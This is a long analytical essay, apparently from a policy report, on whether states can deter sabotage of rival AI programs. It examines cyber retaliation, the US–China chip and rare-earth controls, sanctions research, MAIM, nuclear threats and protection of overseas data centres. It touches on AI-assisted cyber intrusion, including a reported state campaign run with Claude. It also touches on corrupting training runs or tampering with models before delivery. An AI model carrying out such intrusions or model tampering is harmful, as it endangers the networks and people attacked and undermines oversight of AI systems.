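Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could let a state reveal a cyber capability without losing its ability to threaten an attack. A state that reveals its only way into a network loses that access, but if its AI systems keep finding new ways in, it can reveal some and still pose a threat. AI agents could also watch many networks at once and repair the state's access whenever a software update threatened to cut it off. Doing this without AI would take far more staff than any hacking unit has.

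Some of this was already happening by early 2026. Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used its model Claude at almost every stage of a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. In a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted in a large body of software, up from 37% a year earlier. But as of March 2026, Bahrami and colleagues could find no complete public example of an AI-enabled campaign with strategic effects. Models have improved since then, so this is weak evidence about what the best hacking units can do now.

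The same systems help defenders. In that contest they also repaired 68% of the planted flaws. A saboteur with a strong AI program of its own would use it to fix flaws in its systems before its victim could exploit them. Bahrami and colleagues think attackers have the edge for now, because they need only one way in and don't have to wait for approval from cautious institutions. Both lead authors work for AI security companies, which may incline them to take the threat seriously. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* takes no position on which side AI will favor, and notes that scholars had not agreed on which side had the advantage before AI.

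A great power that has just sabotaged its rival's AI program is about the hardest target for a cyberattack, because it will expect retaliation and will probably have better AI than the victim from then on.

### Would the victim lose its best hackers too?

If the victim uses AI to carry out cyberattacks, sabotage of its AI program could also weaken its ability to retaliate. Such sabotage would be less of a problem for missiles and submarines. The damage would depend on what the saboteur did and where the victim kept copies of its models.

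Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes, which fit in the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. Running the model would take more memory, and a large hacking operation would run many copies at once, but even a few thousand chips would have less than 1% of the computing power at Colossus 2. A cyber command could keep that many in a guarded building far from any training site. Something like this may already exist, since Claude was reportedly in use on classified Pentagon networks by January 2026.

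Even a state with no surviving copy of its own models could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Russian military intelligence has used malware that gets instructions from a Chinese open-weight model as it runs. These models would be weaker than the ones a leading country had lost, but its hackers would still have some AI help. A cyberattack can also do serious damage without such models, as Stuxnet did before any of them existed.

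A fire or missile strike at a training site would leave the victim's cyber force largely intact at first. Tampering with a model before delivery could do more harm, as it could with nuclear command, so a careful cyber unit would keep an older, thoroughly tested version even though it would be less capable.

Any surviving copy of the model would also fall behind newer ones. Bahrami and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, and the pace may be faster now. At the seven-month rate, a model frozen for a year could complete tasks only about 30% as long as the newest models could. After two years, which is roughly how long a large site might take to rebuild, that would fall to about 9%. The saboteur's defenses would also keep improving.

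The victim can at least tell the saboteur that several military sites hold working copies of its models without making those copies less useful, because this doesn't reveal which software flaws the models will find. If it announced a particular flaw, the saboteur could fix it. The saboteur would have to take the claim partly on trust, since it can't count the copies by satellite as it can missile silos.

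The victim's access to the saboteur's networks would probably decay sooner than the models would. Suppose the victim had hidden access to 40 networks and, without its best AI to maintain that access, lost a tenth of what remained every month. It would have access to about 21 networks after six months and 11 after a year. Investigators might need that long to establish who corrupted a training run, so the victim would have to choose between retaliating early on weak evidence and waiting while it lost more of its access.

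## Could it answer with economic measures?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by refusing to sell it the best chips, and China has retaliated with trade restrictions of its own. This is the closest thing to a peacetime record of how a state responds when a rival holds back its AI program. Export controls differ from sabotage, though, because they block purchases of new chips without damaging the ones a country already has, and because governments announce them, so nobody has to investigate who was responsible. China would probably respond more harshly if someone destroyed its data centers.

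### From Micron to gallium

The first controls, issued on October 7, 2022, required licenses for selling China advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and the machines for making them. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power that the most advanced AI models need.

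China had no comparable chips to withhold. It complained to the World Trade Organization, and in May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them. Micron said this threatened about half its sales to companies headquartered in China, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. The US government nevertheless extended the controls in October 2023 to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay just within the original limits.

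China next turned to metals. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, radar and infrared optics. China produced about 98% of the world's gallium. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to antimony, which goes into ammunition and flame retardants. After Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory on December 2, 2024, China banned exports of all three metals to the United States the next day.

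The ban hurt some buyers, but Washington kept its chip controls. The price of antimony more than tripled during 2024 as supplies from China dwindled. However, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 cost to build. Some metal also got through. Reuters found that in the five months after the ban, the United States imported more antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico than in almost the previous three years combined.

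### Rare earths and the truce

On April 4, 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven of the 17 metals known as rare earths. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for the magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents the licensing requirement as retaliation for the chip controls. But the immediate cause was probably Donald Trump's tariffs, because China introduced the requirement and its own tariffs on the same day, two days after he announced his.

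The shortage soon threatened factories in the United States and Europe. Ford stopped making one of its cars in Chicago for a week in May. Washington responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts to China, then lifted those restrictions in the early summer in return for more rare earths. In July it also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker AI chip. It had blocked those sales in April, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal over magnets. China had finally got the United States to relax a chip control, although Nvidia had also lobbied for this.

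The next round began on September 29, 2025, when the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On October 9 China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses, which directly threatened the supply chain of the American AI program. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

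Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30. The United States suspended its new ownership rule and cut some tariffs. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licensing system. In November it also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept a separate ban on selling such goods to the American military, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

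The US then relaxed its chip policy further. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under a January 2026 rule, officials began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips and that an American laboratory had tested the exports. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

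China had therefore gained more from its rare earths in one year than from its other measures in the previous two. The controls remained, however. Trump was also more willing to sell chips than Biden had been, so it is hard to say how much of the change Chinese pressure caused.

### The truce at the end of 2026

China continued to restrict rare earth exports selectively during the truce. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the country's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but that it limited supplies to the United States and began restricting sales to Japan in January. In August it sent the United States 512 tonnes of magnets, 13% less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). A former Chinese official quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*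 (2026) said that China had learned to fulfil its promises in stages, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

Washington did become tougher in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad. BIS (2026) said it was bringing the limits on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They also need one to send the chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold Morrison Foerster gives converts to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

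The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet on November 24 the ministry extended the suspension of its metals ban to January 27, 2027, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension of the October rare-earth controls now runs to January 10.

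The threat of losing rare earths did not prevent the November rule. The administration was under domestic pressure because of a scandal over chip smuggling and suspected Chinese espionage involving Nvidia. China seems to have cared more about preserving the truce than about punishing the United States quickly. A sabotaged government might make the same choice if it had a trade deal to protect.

### Why this kind of leverage wears out

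The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that trade, finance and communications depend on networks in which a few companies or places handle much of the traffic. A government with legal power over one of these hubs can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

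American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. The United States can therefore restrict chips that a Taiwanese company makes. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, and in October 2025 it copied the American method by imposing controls on foreign products that depend on Chinese ones.

Using a chokepoint encourages others to find a way around it. China discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip soon after the United States allowed its sale, and it has invested heavily in Huawei and other domestic suppliers. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington can't punish China by withholding chips that China isn't buying.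 In July 2025 the Pentagon likewise bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

Finding substitutes can take a very long time, though. China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands in 2010, and Japan then invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. Sixteen years later, it still had not secured enough alternative supply of the metals that are hardest to replace. Its imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82%, to 13 tons, in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). The newspaper has an obvious interest in making China look indispensable, but the figures come from Japan's finance ministry.

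### What sanctions have achieved elsewhere

The standard count of sanctions comes from the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues examined 204 cases since the First World War. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They called a case a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9, which requires at least a 3 on both.

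By this standard, 34% of the cases succeeded. The rate was about half when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, but only about a fifth when it wanted to stop a military adventure. Protecting an AI program from a rival that considers the program a mortal danger is probably closer to stopping a military adventure.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He attributed 18 to the use of force and found no sign that the target had conceded in another eight. He considered six to be ordinary trade disputes and three unclear. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape gave sanctions credit only when they worked alone, although governments usually combine them with other kinds of pressure.

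Elliott's approach seems more useful for deterring sabotage, because a victim that can also threaten cyberattacks or missile strikes doesn't need sanctions to succeed on their own. But if the victim is too afraid of escalation to use anything except sanctions, Pape's count is the more relevant warning.

Both counts also leave out threats that succeeded before any sanctions were imposed. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner studied American disputes over matters such as trade and labor standards. He found that many targets gave in when threatened, and that they conceded more than targets did after sanctions had begun. A government that intends to yield would rather do so before sanctions damage it, so the targets that end up sanctioned are the more stubborn ones, and they make up the recorded failures.

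No one knows how often this happens between great powers. A state that decides against sabotage for fear of sanctions is unlikely to admit it, and no one can count the chip controls that Washington might have introduced in 2026 without the threat to its rare earths. In an earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that states are most eager to sanction their adversaries but get the smallest concessions from them, because an adversary fears that giving in now will weaken it in the next dispute. Allies worry less about this. The states most likely to sabotage each other's AI programs are adversaries, so his argument is another reason for caution about relying on economic threats.

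### How well would economic threats deter a saboteur?

A saboteur could be fairly sure that its victim would impose some economic punishment, because sanctions kill nobody directly and carry little risk of nuclear war. Many are also lawful even if the sabotage does not count as an armed attack. American presidents already have much of the authority they would need. A 2015 executive order lets the government freeze the assets of people responsible for serious cyberattacks, including those that damage critical infrastructure or significantly disrupt a computer network.

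A government can also choose how severe its economic measures are. On August 5, 2026, China responded to American restrictions on goods ranging from cotton to drones by tightening controls on exports of drone parts, penalizing seven American organizations and opening an investigation into imported office equipment, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The controls on drone parts took effect the same day. A victim of sabotage could start with steps like these and add more as its evidence improved. It could also reverse them if it found it had blamed the wrong country, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

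Suspended measures are especially easy to threaten. China could restore its ban on gallium just by letting the suspension lapse, and American companies know what would follow.

Economic measures usually take time to do harm, because companies have stocks and can often find another supplier. Rare earths are an exception, since China's April 2025 export controls were disrupting car factories within about six weeks. But a saboteur that knows when it will attack can buy extra supplies beforehand, which carmakers such as Ford could not do. China, for example, could stockpile foreign chipmaking equipment before attacking an American data center, although unusual purchases might reveal its plan.

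In the invented example used earlier, sanctions that cost the saboteur 20 units were too weak to deter it even if they were certain. They might do better if they lasted. Suppose they cost 20 units in the first year and the cost then falls by a share $d$ every year as the saboteur finds substitutes. The total cost is

$$C = 20 + 20(1-d) + 20(1-d)^2 + \cdots = \frac{20}{d}$$

With a 70% chance of attribution and a 90% chance of sanctions, $C$ would have to exceed about 95 units to outweigh the saboteur's expected gain of 60, which requires $d$ to be below 21%. If the saboteur replaced a third of what it was missing each year, $C$ would be only 60 units. So sanctions on something like dysprosium might be enough, but not sanctions on something like antimony, which soon arrived through Thailand and Mexico.

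Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the victim keeps the sanctions in place indefinitely and the saboteur's leaders care as much about losses in ten years as about losses now. The 2025 truce came three weeks after China announced its harshest controls. Both governments were hurting their own companies as well as each other's, and both wanted to stop.

The sanctions that would hurt a large economy most would also hurt the sabotaged state most. A 2023 report by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that if the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, sanctioned China's largest banks in a crisis over Taiwan, at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows would be at immediate risk. A saboteur could reasonably doubt that the United States would impose such sanctions over a ruined training run.

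The United States has also already imposed some of its strongest economic measures on China. It refuses to sell China the most advanced chips and the machines to make them, so it can't threaten to cut off those sales if China sabotages an American laboratory. It could still restrict parts and repairs for the older machines that Chinese factories rely on, or promise to relax existing controls if China refrains from sabotage. Russia would be even harder to deter this way, because Western governments have sanctioned most of its major banks and much of its trade since 2022. China's economic threats to deter American sabotage would look stronger, since American manufacturers still depend on Chinese rare earths.

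### Would it help to agree on sanctions in advance?

A state and its allies could agree in advance on the economic measures they would impose if any of their AI programs were attacked. This would make it harder for the saboteur to switch to other suppliers, and it might save months of negotiation. If China were the saboteur, for instance, the participation of the Netherlands and Japan would matter more than that of most larger economies, because they make chip manufacturing equipment that China cannot yet replace.

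Victor Cha, a political scientist, proposed something similar in *Collective Resilience* (2023) as a defense against Chinese economic pressure. Countries that China has targeted would promise to retaliate together if it targeted any of them again. Cha calculated that these countries sell China more than $46 billion a year of goods for which they supply over 70% of its imports. Such a group would have some leverage even without sanctions on Chinese banks. But each member would have to risk its own trade with China over an attack on another member, and some might prefer to take over the business the others gave up.

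The best-known recent attempt to deter an attack by preparing sanctions in advance failed. In December 2021 the G7 warned Russia that invading Ukraine would bring "massive consequences and severe cost," and American and European officials spent the following weeks drafting the sanctions. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. A month later President Joe Biden told reporters, "Sanctions never deter," although members of his administration had said before the invasion that the sanctions were meant to deter it.

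Biden's remark goes too far, partly because the warning was vague about the most damaging step. Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined this, and a punishment can't deter an attacker who hasn't imagined it. But the International Monetary Fund forecast in April 2022 that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, and it shrank by about 2% or less. If Vladimir Putin expected his economy to cope, he predicted the effect of the sanctions better than many economists did.

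An agreement that specified its sanctions would avoid some of this vagueness, but the saboteur would learn from a detailed list what to stockpile. The allies could publish a minimum response and keep the rest secret.

Making the sanctions automatic is hard because someone still has to decide that the attack happened and who carried it out. In 2018 Senators Marco Rubio and Chris Van Hollen introduced a bill that would have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia if the director of national intelligence found that it had interfered in an American election, but Congress never passed it. A 1991 law requires sanctions on states that use chemical or biological weapons. After Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in England in March 2018, the United States took until August to make the formal finding that triggered the first sanctions. The law called for a second, tougher round about three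 months later, but the Trump administration didn't impose it until August 2019, roughly nine months late.

European governments have been slower. The European Union created a system of sanctions for cyberattacks in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, for attacks that included the WannaCry and NotPetya malware of 2017. All its member states have to agree before it can sanction anyone, so a saboteur would need only one sympathetic government to block or weaken the response. A smaller group could act faster, and it might require two or three members' intelligence services to confirm the culprit before the first sanctions took effect. That could work after a missile strike or a large, visible cyberattack. But if the saboteur had quietly corrupted a training run, the allies would have to trust the victim's government and the records of a private company that might compete with their own companies.

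## Would the threat stop a rival that fears losing the AI race, and could it be strengthened?

In the invented example, successful sabotage was worth 100 units to the saboteur. A government that expected its rival to build superintelligence and then dominate it might value sabotage far more. If success were worth 1,000 units and still had a 60% chance, the saboteur's expected gain would rise from 60 units to 600, while the chance of attribution would stay at 70%.

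| Retaliation | Expected punishment if retaliation is certain | Chance of retaliation needed if sabotage is worth 100 | Chance needed if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 14 | Even certainty is too little | Even certainty is too little |
| Conventional | 105 | About 57% | Even certainty is too little |
| Economic and conventional | 119 | About 50% | Even certainty is too little |
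| Nuclear | 7,000 | About 0.9% | About 8.6% |

Greater resolve would not make the conventional threat work, because even a saboteur certain of retaliation expects to lose only 105 units. Perfect attribution would raise that expected loss to 150. The nuclear threat could still work, but the saboteur would have to believe there was about a one-in-twelve chance that the victim would use nuclear weapons over its data centers.

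A figure like 1,000 could come from a government's fear of domination by a rival. The earlier discussion of national survival treated domination as a loss of 10,000 units, as bad as a large nuclear war. On that scale, sabotage is worth 1,000 units to a government that thinks it would remove a 10% chance of domination, and 100 units to one that thinks it would remove a 1% chance. The more of this risk a government thinks sabotage would remove, the more reason it has to attack and the harder it is to deter.

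Making a threat that leaves nuclear war partly to chance, as Schelling suggested, also gets harder, because the overall risk needed to deter the saboteur rises from 0.6% to 6%. If nuclear war would harm the victim 100 times as much as preventing the sabotage would benefit it, and the threat has a one-in-five chance of failing, the highest risk worth taking is 4%. The victim might also value its program ten times as highly, which would raise that limit to 40%, but then both governments would be willing to run a large risk of nuclear war over the same buildings.

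Rivals may not be this frightened. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the AI competition as gradual and expect no sudden moment of strategic defeat. In a chapter for Perry World House, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller writes that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. A moderate threat may be enough to deter a government that thinks this way. It would no longer be enough if that government changed its mind, which is most likely when superintelligence looks close and the program is most worth protecting.

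### A threat to sabotage and a threat to retaliate

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed MAIM, which depends on the leader in AI believing that its rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance. A believable threat of retaliation weakens MAIM by making those rivals less likely to attack.

Suppose the leader would gain 100 units by finishing its project and lose 100 if sabotage wrecked it. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 50%. If attacks work 60% of the time, the leader will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 83% likely to attack. If fear of retaliation lowers that likelihood to 50%, the chance of successful sabotage falls to 30%, and the leader continues.

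Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that disrupting it would be self-defense rather than aggression, much like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They reply to critics who warn of escalation that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Their reply doesn't settle whether the state leading the race would retaliate if sabotaged. If that state thought its project was legitimate, it would be unlikely to accept that it had started the war.

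One of their examples even supports the case for threatening retaliation. To show that a vague red line can deter, they note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has taken down the US power grid. If such a threat protects the grid, a similar one might protect data centers, including from the sabotage on which MAIM depends. However, the grid may have survived for other reasons, such as the lack of any strong motive to attack it in peacetime.

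Wildeford and Delaney think that rivals might be deterred from MAIM attacks, and that China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They describe an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good agreement on red lines. It would also leave open a decisive American victory, which is what a frightened rival would want to prevent.

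In a later paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney argues that someone who prefers an American lead to MAIM should want a credible commitment to severe retaliation. Someone who prefers MAIM should instead want data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and security below the highest level, so that rivals can monitor the program and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Delaney also thinks the United States would be more willing to accept a slowdown if China slowed its own program too. A saboteur that kept racing after disabling its rival's program would be much more likely to provoke retaliation.

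Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage isn't believable. In the 2025 commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or know reliably when the critical moment had come. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They also pointed out that a leading country that stops its program loses much the same thing as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still slow a determined leader and steer it away from the riskiest methods.

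*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The opponent must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and the defender must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The opponent must believe that the defender can and will act. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the opponent must be responsive to such harm. MIRI finds that MAIM fails mainly on the red lines, because AI improves gradually and a rival cannot easily tell how advanced a program is. Sabotage would probably also only delay a program, so the threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would increase the danger of escalation.

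A threat to retaliate for sabotage meets some of these conditions better, because an attack on a data center is a distinct event, unlike gradual progress toward superintelligence. The victim can say plainly that it will not tolerate missile strikes on its data centers, and it has the means to respond. But it may not notice malicious code in a training run, and its willingness to retaliate is in doubt. A saboteur that fears losing the AI race would also consider retaliation the lesser harm, unless it takes the nuclear risk seriously.

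In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if AI companies become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on threatening missile strikes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) A state might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was inside. They also expect any balance MAIM creates to be temporary, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. But they think an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they don't claim to know whether the race or MAIM is worse. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence.

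*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding AI-designed "wonder weapons," repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. In the basic game, both players already suffer sabotage and still choose it, so threatening more sabotage would add little. Retaliation in another domain might change their choice if it did enough damage. Root finds that shared dangers, such as AI escaping human control, could also create conditions for cooperation.

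The leader could try to combine the two threats. It would promise to retaliate for sabotage of ordinary AI development, but let its rival inspect any project in which AI systems did AI research on their own. The rival would then have less reason to attack early and would know better when an attack might go unpunished. However, the leader would have to expose its most valuable project, and it might call every project ordinary to avoid inspection.

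### Could an AI lead disarm the victim?

The nuclear threat depends on the forces that would carry it out. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the design and testing and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would spend a tenth as much as the attacker. Pimpale cites the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. Much of this is office work that AI might do.

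The leader could then afford radar satellites that look for the wakes of submarines, laser satellites that can see about 200 meters below the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites find. It could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. More accurate weapons would also need smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a leader less reluctant to order it.

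Others doubt that anyone could rely on such a system. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani say submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks almost all radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find them all at once. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. Winter-Levy acknowledges that temporary opportunities can arise, because the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. A very fast jump in AI might also leave the other side no time to respond.

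In another chapter for Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues more broadly that even a superintelligent adviser couldn't reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike has thousands of steps and nobody can test the whole thing beforehand. The defender can use decoys, hide submarines in large lakes or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would bypass missile defenses.

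In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure who is right. They note that nuclear weapons are old, simple and not connected to networks, which limits what hackers can do. A worried government could also delegate or automate the decision to launch, as some of the wargame teams did, though this would raise the risk of accidental war.

Unless AI progress were extraordinarily fast, a saboteur would still face the victim's full arsenal because it could not build defenses in time. The satellites and interceptors it would need take years to build and are hard to hide, while the victim would probably retaliate within months of identifying the saboteur.

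An AI lead may matter more before any sabotage happens. If the future victim is pulling ahead, better missile defenses would make its threats more believable. In the invented example, a large nuclear strike carried an expected loss of 9,000 units for the victim, and defenses that prevented 95% of the damage would reduce this to 450. But a rival that expected those defenses would have a much stronger motive for sabotage. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, so the rival would want to attack before the victim's threat became more believable.

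Even a nuclear arsenal that nobody can destroy deters only some attacks. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify a nuclear exchange. The United States has more at stake in its own AI program than in Ukraine's territory, but losing the program would still be very different from being invaded.

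### Should the victim say what would bring retaliation?

A government could start by saying publicly that it would retaliate for sabotage of its AI program. As of July 2026, the United States had not said this about privately owned AI assets. Some broader promises might apply. For example, NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead its members to invoke their mutual defense clause, but it decides case by case and has not said how severe the attack would have to be.

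Mueller thinks explicit red lines make a threat more believable, but an opponent can then safely go right up to the line. Leaders also dislike promises that limit their choices, and recent American and Russian leaders have failed to act on several such promises. Delaney gives an example of useful vagueness in which nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

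Suppose a vague warning leads the saboteur to expect a 30% chance of conventional retaliation for any sabotage. If sabotage is worth 100 units to the saboteur, deterrence requires a 57% chance, so the warning fails. If the victim instead threatens to retaliate for attacks that kill people or destroy a data center, the saboteur might put the chance at 80% for those attacks and 5% for anything milder. It would then use malicious code instead of missiles.

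That could still be worthwhile, because tampering is less likely to start a war. The government could deter some of the tampering by promising at least economic sanctions for any confirmed sabotage, without stating the maximum response. It would then have to impose the sanctions even if doing so endangered a trade truce. An explicit nuclear promise would be much more dangerous because of the commitment trap.

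### Tying hands and sinking costs

In a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it badly if it backs down, such as making a public promise. Or it can sink costs by spending money it won't get back whatever happens, for example on moving troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely if the opponent challenges them anyway.

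Retaliation was worth 50 units to the victim. If it would lose a further 30 by breaking a public promise to retaliate, it would carry out conventional strikes even if their expected loss rose from 45 to almost 80. The promise makes the threat more believable, but it also creates a milder form of the commitment trap.

Sunk costs work differently, because the money is gone by the time the victim has to decide whether to retaliate. They can still show how much a government cares about preventing sabotage. Suppose preventing it is worth 100 units to a government that would retaliate and only 40 to one that would not. Spending 60 on forces to deter sabotage makes sense only for the first government, so a saboteur that sees the spending can tell which it faces. A permanent team to investigate attacks on AI companies might be a better purchase than missiles, because it would improve attribution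 without threatening anyone, while new missiles could make the rival fear a first strike.

Mueller mentions a harsher way to make escalation look likely, which is to put possible targets near civilians. A saboteur would know that bombing such a data center could kill hundreds of people and enrage the country. This is the reverse of Delaney's suggestion to build in remote places, and it would use the neighbors as a tripwire without their consent. It also would not deter sabotage by malicious code.

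Even if all these signals convince the saboteur that retaliation is certain, the expected punishment from conventional strikes rises only to 105 units. That is enough to deter a saboteur that expects to gain 60 units, but far too little to deter one that expects to gain 600.

### Promises to defend data centers abroad

A threat to retaliate is weaker when the data center is in another country. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that if the United States came to depend on such sites, as it depends on Taiwan for chips, it might have to commit to defending them. Host governments could also use that dependence as leverage in other disputes.

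Such a commitment might resemble the US promise to Qatar. In October 2025, after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Trump signed an executive order saying the United States would regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to US peace and security. The order lists military action among the possible responses. A data center could count as critical infrastructure, but corrupting a model inside it would probably not be an armed attack. A later president could also easily revoke the order.

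If a saboteur put the chance of conventional retaliation at 25% for a site abroad, compared with 50% for one at home, the expected punishment would be about 26 units. A firm guarantee might make the threat as strong abroad as at home, but even the threat at home was slightly too weak. The guarantor would also take on the risk of a war in the host's region, and companies might feel safer building in dangerous places. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 suggest that another promise to retaliate would do little to deter an attacker already at war with the United States.

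It may be easier to keep the most important work at home. Brookings notes that computers that answer users' questions need to be fairly close to them, but training can happen almost anywhere. A company could therefore serve customers from the Gulf while training its best models in the United States, if it could get enough electricity there. An attack abroad would still do damage, but the national AI program would survive it.

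### Making the attack less likely to work

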